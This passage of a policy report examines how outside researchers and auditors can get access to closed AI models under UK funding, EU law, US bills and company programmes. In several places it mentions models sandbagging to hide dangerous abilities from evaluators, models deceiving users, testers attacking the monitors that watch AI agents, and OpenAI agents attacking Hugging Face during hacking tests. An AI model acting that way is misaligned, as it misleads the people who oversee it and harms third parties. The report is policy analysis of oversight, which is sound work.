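Both models risk paying for research that would have happened without them. The Alignment Project may have funded some academics who would have done the same work anyway. Resolution offers salaries well above those at universities and non-profits, and many of the people it hires will already be working on alignment. When it absorbed Timaeus, it gained a team whose research was already under way. Such a merger adds to knowledge only through work the team couldn't have done without better resources, and through the work of anyone who enters the field to fill the gaps.

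A sensible funder would probably start with many small grants and then offer the best teams enough money to grow. Resolution shows that large grants exist, but without a second round of the Alignment Project, Britain has fewer teams with small grants to consider for the next large one.

### Cash and computing in Britain's later commitments

Britain is nevertheless putting more into AI research. The government has promised AISI a further £120 million in cash, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. AISI also has to test models and pay staff, so outside researchers can expect only part of this money. The government is also backing university laboratories for fundamental AI research. These could suit long projects like the Stanford work on optimisers, though "fundamental" research may equally mean inventing more capable systems.

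Nvidia has pledged computing valued at $250 million over five years. That is nominally $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in total, but the computing may cost Nvidia much less to supply. The pledge would greatly help a group that has staff but lacks processors. Researchers can't use it to pay salaries, so the 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and turned down would still need someone to fund their staff.

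## Access required by law in the European Union

A grant can pay for research on a closed model, but it does not oblige the developer to give researchers access. A law can require access, and the European Union (EU) already has one that does so for social media. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, lets approved researchers demand data from the 28 platforms and search engines now classed as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's AI Act provides for much deeper access to AI models, but it gives that power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not to researchers.

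### How researchers obtain a platform's data

As the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) explains, Article 40 has two routes. Researchers who want data that is already visible on a platform, such as public posts, apply to the company under paragraph 12. For non-public data, such as records of how a platform's algorithms choose what to recommend, they apply to a public authority under paragraph 4. This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when a set of detailed rules called a delegated act took effect. It has five steps:

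1. The researcher applies through an EU web portal to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most of the largest platforms that is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data secure. The project must study "systemic risks" to the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and must need the data it asks for. Applicants also commit to publishing their results free of charge.
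3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40 allows two grounds. Either the platform doesn't have the data, or providing it would create serious risks to the security of the service or to confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform has to suggest another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides.
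5. After any mediation, the two sides sign an agreement and the researcher gets access, which the regulator can later withdraw.

A platform that thinks a researcher has no right to any access may have to appeal quickly under Irish law, according to the Irish law firm Matheson's guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

Platforms also have to publish information that helps researchers frame their requests, since researchers can't ask for data they don't know about. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) covers this duty alongside the rules on sharing the data itself. Some platforms are preparing catalogues of the data they hold.

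### Few applications and slow decisions

Three researchers from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that it failed five of seven conditions.

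One failure was a formality, because the documents meant to prove that the team's members worked at universities were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The researchers had filed with the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The other four were more substantial. The team had not said enough about its commercial independence, its data security, why it needed the data for the periods it asked for, or what it would publish.

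Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, and they had prepared the application to the standard that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure and that a university has to involve its lawyers and security staff from the start. They accept the strict standard because the data is so sensitive. They also blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published guidance.

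By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission described them as under assessment and gave no number of approvals. In a note written after the Irish regulator issued guidance in February, Matheson reported that the regulator had not yet sent any requests to platforms. The second route had therefore produced very little in its first months, though the delay so far came from vetting, not from platforms' objections.

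Companies can obstruct researchers' access when they vet the requests themselves, as they do for public data. X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Marsh and Seiling (2026) note in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X was offering researchers the same data that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

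Researchers have since made some progress. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free access for a study of the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) interprets the ruling to mean that researchers can sue in their own country. In July the Commission accepted X's promises to make access free and speed up its vetting. But the duty to give access had applied since 2023. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) also points out that too little of the plan is public to tell how the new vetting will work.

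On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines. OpenAI, which had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including data access for vetted researchers. A political scientist might then request records of which websites ChatGPT relies on to answer questions about an election. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to the search function. Article 40 was written for platforms' data, and OpenAI would have an obvious trade-secret objection to a request for the weights or activations of the model behind ChatGPT.

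### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable. The law presumes that the stricter rules apply to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider is complying with the law when the provider's documents are not enough to tell.

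The law, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission specified those means in July 2026. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This would cover an experiment like Anthropic's replacement of Texas with California. The access can include, and go beyond, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

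The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds for this access, so that a provider cannot comply by offering an interface too slow to use. It can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could learn the tests and train its model to pass them, as Casper and colleagues feared.

The Commission must explain why it wants access and set a deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Before requesting access, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

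The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or directly from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a link does not automatically disqualify an expert, but a researcher with a grant from an AI company might have to explain it before examining that company's model. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

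Experts must keep what they learn confidential. This is a reasonable condition for seeing the weights during a safety inspection, but it seriously limits scientific research, because someone who discovered, for example, how a closed model represents its users might be unable to publish the details.

### The first two months of enforcement

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used them in late August, when it sent formal requests for information under Article 91, which covers documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

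One set of requests concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It does not appear to have announced any such evaluation by early October.

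On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had been involved in security incidents, the European Commission's spokesman said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Using the powers well will take skilled people. An inspector with full technical access could still miss a hidden fault, as the blue team at Britain's AISI did even though it had the model's weights. In a 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models said that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. They praised the office's existing staff but said there were few of them. They recommended copying AISI, which pays well above normal government rates and recruits directly from AI companies.

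### What companies promise outside evaluators

The safety code is one chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and Elon Musk's AI company has signed only the safety chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not signed, so it has not made the promises described here, but it must still obey the Act.

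The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out separate commitments for the periods before and after a model's release.

Before release, signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators should get adequate access "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", and the model version with the fewest safeguards. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its output probabilities.) They should also get relevant information about the training data, enough computing and engineering support, and enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This goes well beyond black-box access, but "as appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation. A company could decide that a chat interface is appropriate, and the evaluator, unlike a platform researcher, has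 no regulator to appeal to.

The requirement for outside evaluators has two exceptions. A company can go without them if it looked early for qualified ones and found none, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which generally requires scores no higher than the earlier model's on relevant benchmarks. A new frontier model would rarely meet the second condition, since developers usually release one because it scores higher.

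Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to the most capable version on the market, its written chain of thought where there is one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards lets evaluators separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. But this promise doesn't explicitly include activations or gradients, and a company can fulfil it through an ordinary API.

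The protection from retaliation belongs to this later stage. A signatory may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, which should rule out both lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- misuse confidential user data;
- deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public;
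- use their findings to threaten anyone; or
- ignore the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. This is a much clearer right to publish than the Alignment Project gave its grantees, but it covers only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria. An academic who investigates the model through a personal account must rely on whatever voluntary protection the company offers.

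### Supervision is not research

| Rule | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider can get | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | National regulator | A platform's non-public data | Research into systemic risks |
| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Up to an employee's access or more, including weights | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risks |
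| Code of Practice, before release | The company | Activations, gradients and raw scores, "as appropriate" | Assessing systemic risks |
| Code of Practice, after release | The company, under published criteria | Free use of the best version and its least protected counterpart | Monitoring systemic risks |

Neither Article 92 nor the code gives academics a right to study a model's internals. A professor can join the scientific panel or answer a call for experts, but the Commission chooses the model and the question. The code includes supporting "scientific study" of models with academia among 11 example methods for monitoring a model after release, but companies only have to take the list into account.

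The AI Act does give the public a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. These summaries might have shown the Bonn team what kinds of text had gone into the models whose toxic personas it was studying, but the team could not have used them to search those texts for stories of villains.

### Copying Article 40 for AI models

The EU could close the gap by combining its two laws, using Article 40's procedure to decide who gets access and Article 92's technical means to provide it. Suppose a university group wants to know whether a closed model has a toxic persona feature like the one OpenAI found. The group would apply to the AI Office, which would check the group's independence, security and reasons for needing the model's activations. The Office would then send the developer a request. The developer might object to releasing large files of activations and offer instead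 to let the group run its experiments on the company's servers. The Office would decide whether that was good enough, and the group would publish its results.

The case for such a law is strongest for studies that could embarrass a developer. Article 40 also rightly requires a company that objects to propose an alternative instead of refusing.

The most serious objection is that someone could steal the weights. Remote access with a cap on outgoing data, as Bau proposes, would make copying them very slow. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines safeguards for this kind of remote evaluation that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. Companies that signed the code have already agreed to secure their interfaces to unreleased weights, for instance by limiting the rate of output.

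Remote access reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could take over any new user's account. If each project had a one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a serious leak, 100 projects a year would create about a 10% annual chance of at least one such leak. That is a good reason to start with a few projects and to run the most sensitive experiments in a secure facility with no outside connection and checks on whatever leaves the room.

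Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a discovery about how a model works may itself be one. A secure facility keeps a researcher from taking files, but the researcher still has to publish findings. The code's limit of 30 business days is a reasonable compromise, because the company can ask for a detail to be removed but can't suppress the finding. A public authority would have to settle the remaining disputes, such as whether a paper may describe a closed model's architecture.

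Research on a model's internals raises fewer problems with personal data than research on social media, because most experiments can use invented prompts, whereas a researcher studying TikTok needs to know what real people posted and saw. Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, so researchers would need rules for handling those details. Studies of how people use a model would need real conversations, but these could stay in the secure facility, and researchers could take out only totals and averages.

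The main cost would probably be staff time. If a developer hosted 20 projects a year, each using 1,000 processor-hours at $4 an hour and one month of an engineer's time at $40,000, computing would cost $80,000 and engineering $800,000. These figures are invented and exclude the cost of building a secure interface, but the sums are small for a company that trains frontier models. They could be large for a start-up, so the duty should apply only to models with systemic risk. The code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under those rules.

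Public authorities may struggle with the work more than the companies do. The Dutch team waited 80 working days for a refusal. If its request had been approved, an objection from the platform could have added another month, bringing the total to nearly five months. An AI developer might replace a model in that time. The AI Office could save time by approving a team and its method once, then letting the team study each new version of the model under the same permission.

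Lawmakers would also have to broaden the research purposes Article 40 covers. It applies to research into systemic risks, which the Commission has interpreted generously. *Datenzugang ist kein Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht* recounts that in the X case, the Commission held that researchers need not prove that their data could serve no other purpose. But the provision still has limits. A search for hidden deception in a frontier model would surely qualify, but a study of how the same model adds two numbers probably wouldn't, unless the new law allowed research whose only aim is to find out how the model works.

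## Independent audits and government testing in United States bills and laws

Like Europe's AI Act, a bill before Congress would open frontier companies' records and systems to outsiders, but under the bill these would be private auditors hired by the companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on it with him, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

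### Who is covered, and who checks them

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company's duties depend on its size over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates.

| Developer | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
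|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

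A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in a specified way, such as by helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

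The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own plan. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result.

The bill also requires very large companies to hire an independent verification organization, which judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. It reports at least every six months and also covers models that the company uses only internally. The Under Secretary licenses these verifiers, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed methods. They can subcontract parts of the work to specialists. A university interpretability group could take part this way, though it would be bound by the same confidentiality rules as the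 verifier.

The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause $1 trillion in damage. It passes if the verifier puts the chance of that damage at 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails at 15%, when the expected loss is $150 billion. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well. AISI's blue team couldn't reliably do even the easier task of telling which of five models were hiding their abilities.

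### What auditors can see, and what happens if a company refuses

The yearly auditor is entitled to "all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The company has less freedom to restrict verifiers, because security rules for them must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Verifiers must also describe any significant limit on their access in their reports.

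The bill does not specify access to activations or gradients, or the right to fine-tune a model, so white-box access would depend on what is "reasonably necessary". A verifier could argue that fine-tuning is necessary because it worked best in AISI's sandbagging game. A company could reply that its own test scores are enough. The Under Secretary could settle this in advance through the minimum standards for assessments that the bill requires. If those standards required verifiers to try fine-tuning before trusting a low score on a dangerous task, companies would have little basis for refusing.

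The bill mentions outside auditors' access to weights, training data and source code only in its section on state law, which stops states from requiring such access.

A company that refuses access risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. The US Attorney General, or the attorney general of any state that has signed up to receive the reports, can sue to collect the penalty and can ask a court to order compliance. A verifier can refer the refusal to them but can't compel access itself.

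Refusing for a full year could cost a company $365 million. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, with average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, but 0.7% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company might think that worth paying to protect an important secret, in which case a court order would be the stronger threat.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied such an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years. But refusing an auditor would not by itself be grounds for suspension.

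### The larger draft, and what became of it

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covers schools, job losses and cybersecurity. It combines the two checks into a single "audit and assessment" by a licensed verifier, whereas the July bill lets a company use an unlicensed auditor for the yearly compliance check.

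The draft has more to do with explaining how models work than the FRONTIER Act does. It defines "AI interpretability" as the degree to which people can accurately understand how a model processes information and produces its behaviour, including whether they can identify the causes of harmful or deceptive behaviour. It would also establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, permanently in law and make American leadership in interpretability one of its purposes. The FRONTIER Act contains neither the definition nor a section on CAISI.

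Two other sections of the draft bear on research funding. One covers federal grand challenges in AI, in which teams compete to reach a difficult goal. This format could suit interpretability if someone can define success in advance. The other covers the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing program that NSF runs as a pilot. A statute could make the program more stable than it is as a pilot, although Congress would still have to fund it.

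Neither section is in the FRONTIER Act. If they survive, they are most likely in the bills that went to the House Science Committee, which oversees federal research. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

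The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Then Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

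Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They add that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These audits could expose research that companies now do almost entirely out of public view.

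Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat elected in November to chair the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects both parties to be interested in such rules but is unsure when any would become law, because a Republican president would have to sign what a Democratic Congress passes (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

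### State laws and the fight over them

Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of whether frontier developers comply with its safeguards. The audits begin in 2028. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also plans the CalCompute cluster, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Both states also require companies to report incidents.

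As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill sets no end date for this override of state law, whereas the June draft limited its override to three years. Illinois could therefore lose its audits before the first one takes place. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state law.

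The override could also reduce what the public knows. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Trahan's office said the June draft would displace it. The FRONTIER Act's narrower wording covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably survive.

Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then keep stricter laws. Companies would have to satisfy several sets of rules, which the industry wants to avoid, but a state could try giving auditors deeper access without waiting for Congress. If Illinois required white-box access and its auditors found faults that others had missed, that would be useful evidence for a national rule.

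### Checking a promise is not explaining a model

Suppose a company's plan promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay the release of any model that scores above 60%. A new model scores 45%. An auditor confirms that staff ran the test properly and that the right people approved the release, so the public learns that the company kept its promise. But if the model was sandbagging and could have scored 80%, the score would be misleading even though the audit was accurate.

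A verifier has more reason to question the 45%, because it has to judge whether the company's methods are adequate. It might fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and see the score jump to 80%. This would be a real discovery, but it wouldn't explain how the model hid its ability or what in its training taught it to do so. The verifier could recommend stronger safeguards without knowing either, and it would have another report due within six months.

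Auditors explain a model's behavior mainly when that is the easiest way to reach a verdict. If a verifier can't tell from transcripts whether a company has fixed a fault or only hidden it, looking inside the model may be worth the effort. Auditors also see training records, which the Bonn team lacked when it searched for the origin of toxic personas. An auditor asked why a model had started deceiving its users could search the actual training data.

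Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would learn much less than the verifier. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove whatever was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy, as long as it described what kind of material it had removed and why.

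A verifier's most interesting discovery could easily fall under one of these headings. If the verifier found that a single internal feature controlled whether the model refused dangerous requests, the company could call the feature a trade secret. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that publishing the finding would help attackers switch the feature off. Readers would learn that the verifier had found a weakness in the safeguards, but might not learn what it was.

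Federal or state officials who think a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary, who has 30 days to decide, to review it. Researchers and journalists can't request a review. They also can't get verifiers' reports or the material behind them through the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, because the bill exempts both. The bill gives the verifier no right to publish its findings separately, and the company can bind it to confidentiality.

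The bill creates no procedure for challenging what a company redacts from its yearly audits, which gives them weaker protection from excessive redaction. It is also inconsistent about whether the government sees the full audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while another requires companies to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

The bill's main contribution to public knowledge may come from a different document, the report that every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new model. The report must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under the company's plan, and the company may not knowingly mislead readers about them, although it can redact this report too. Audits would make the published results more credible, because an outsider with access to the company's records could detect an invented score.

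### Would private verifiers develop better tests?

The best argument that audits would advance the science is that someone would pay for better tests. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that rules written into law can't keep up with technology that is hard to measure and changes quickly. It wants the government to set the goal and license competing organisations to work out how to check whether it is met. Verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work was poor.

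Some of the bill's terms support this argument. A verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards that the verifier failed to report. Its licence application must explain how its tests will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, and few people in this field reproduce findings.

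Verifiers' fees could fund a significant amount of research compared with present budgets. If eight companies each paid verifiers $10 million a year and the verifiers spent a tenth of that on new methods (all invented figures), $8 million a year would go to measurement research, a fifth of AI Forge's published total. Verifiers would also learn which tests fail on real products, whereas AISI and Sheshadri and colleagues had to plant faults in open models.

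But competition gives a verifier a reason to keep a good test secret, since publishing it would help its rivals. The bill requires a verifier to describe its methods in its report, but it allows trade secrets to be removed from the public version, and not only the company's own. Private verifiers would therefore have the same reason as developers to underinvest in public knowledge, and they might develop much better tests that university researchers never see.

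The threat of losing a licence may also be too weak to encourage good work. Suppose a careful verifier's clients each have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in any year, and a careless verifier's clients each have a 0.5% chance. With two clients for ten years, the careless verifier has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe, against 98% for the careful one, so its record would usually look just as good. The Under Secretary could catch it sooner by ordering repeat assessments, but only if whoever repeated the work had better methods.

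Victims would also have little recourse, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless the verifiers' wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But full liability would give insurers a reason to examine a verifier's methods closely, and the immunity largely removes that reason.

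### Auditors who need the company's business

A more basic objection is that developers choose and pay the people who check them. Even if a company can't cut a verifier's fee because it dislikes a report, it can hire another verifier next time. A verifier with two clients paying $10 million each would lose half its income if one left. It can please a client without lying if it accepts a weaker test, leaves an odd result unexplored or describes a serious fault as minor.

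The bill addresses some of this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether they were independent enough. However, the ban on payments that depend on results applies only to the yearly audit. For verifiers, who make the more important judgement, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations.

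Those regulations could do more if the Under Secretary assigned verifiers to companies and paid them from a fund that all the companies paid into. The bill already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, so a common fund would be a modest change. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, which would remove some of the competition that Fathom values, but they could still compete for assignments on the quality of their methods, which would be a better basis for competition.

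### Testing by the government instead

A government tester doesn't depend on the companies' fees, so it would lose no income by reporting a fault. It could also run the same test on every company's models, which would make the results easier to compare than reports from competing verifiers that use different methods.

CAISI could probably start sooner, because it already exists and tests frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Very large companies would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier could take six months to deliver its first report. That adds up to two years, not counting the time to process licence applications. Companies could release and replace several generations of models before the first report appeared.

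Under the June draft, a permanent CAISI would evaluate American and foreign systems, catalogue the tests that companies and academics use, and check whether those tests work. Checking the tests would be especially useful because private verifiers have little incentive to show that their own tests are unreliable. CAISI would also support voluntary guidelines on interpretability.

CAISI's independence would also be limited. The same draft tells it to speed up the secure adoption of AI, work with industry and help keep the United States ahead. A report that the leading American model was deceptive would be in tension with those goals, and the CAISI director who published it would owe the job to the Secretary of Commerce. For one of its main duties, CAISI would rely on public information, audit reports and whatever companies volunteered, so like AISI it would have a reason to stay on good terms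 with those companies.

Legal power to demand access, like the European Commission's, would solve that problem. CAISI would then need enough people to use it, and private verifiers could probably offer higher salaries. Verifiers could sensibly do the regular assessments while CAISI repeated a random sample of them. If CAISI rechecked one assessment in five, a verifier that submitted two reports a year on each of two clients would have about a 59% chance of being rechecked at least once that year. This would give the verifier a much more immediate reason to be careful than the small chance of a catastrophe does.

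Government testing wouldn't necessarily tell the public more. CAISI might have to withhold findings that are secret or would help an attacker, and an official summary can be as uninformative as a company's. Whoever does the testing, outside researchers would benefit most if testers had the right to publish their methods, including those that failed, after a short review to remove dangerous details. A company has a fair claim to keep its model's design secret, but a much weaker claim to suppress evidence that a widely used test doesn't work.

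## Access by permission: company programmes and legal protection for researchers

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, and Congress has not required them, so outsiders in the United States mostly study closed models on whatever terms the developers offer. Most researchers get some free queries, while a few organisations now have staff working inside the companies.

### Credits, fellowships and early access

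Companies most often offer researchers credit to use their public interfaces. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 per applicant, and Anthropic and Google have run similar schemes. Company staff choose the recipients, who don't normally need permission to publish. The credit buys only the black-box access available to any paying customer. Anthropic also has a fellowship that brings people into the field by paying them to do several months of safety research with a mentor from its staff. Fellows work mostly on open-weight models and public interfaces, and don't get access to Claude's internals.

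Early access goes to a much smaller group, which regularly includes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

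Anthropic has given METR more documents. For METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside each of two companies. It reported new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October.

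Google DeepMind's terms are harder to establish. According to Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, the company gave outside groups it had selected black-box access for some weeks. Google also took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and afterwards called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. A reader commenting on the report pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that a company could have left the pilot at any time without anyone announcing it. If so, the pilot could not show which companies had something to hide.

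Government testers depend on permission too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with both bodies as voluntary. OpenAI later said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

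Testers also benefit from keeping their questions out of a developer's records. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said evaluators could ask it to keep no data, but that this wasn't always possible before a release.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Wijk and Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

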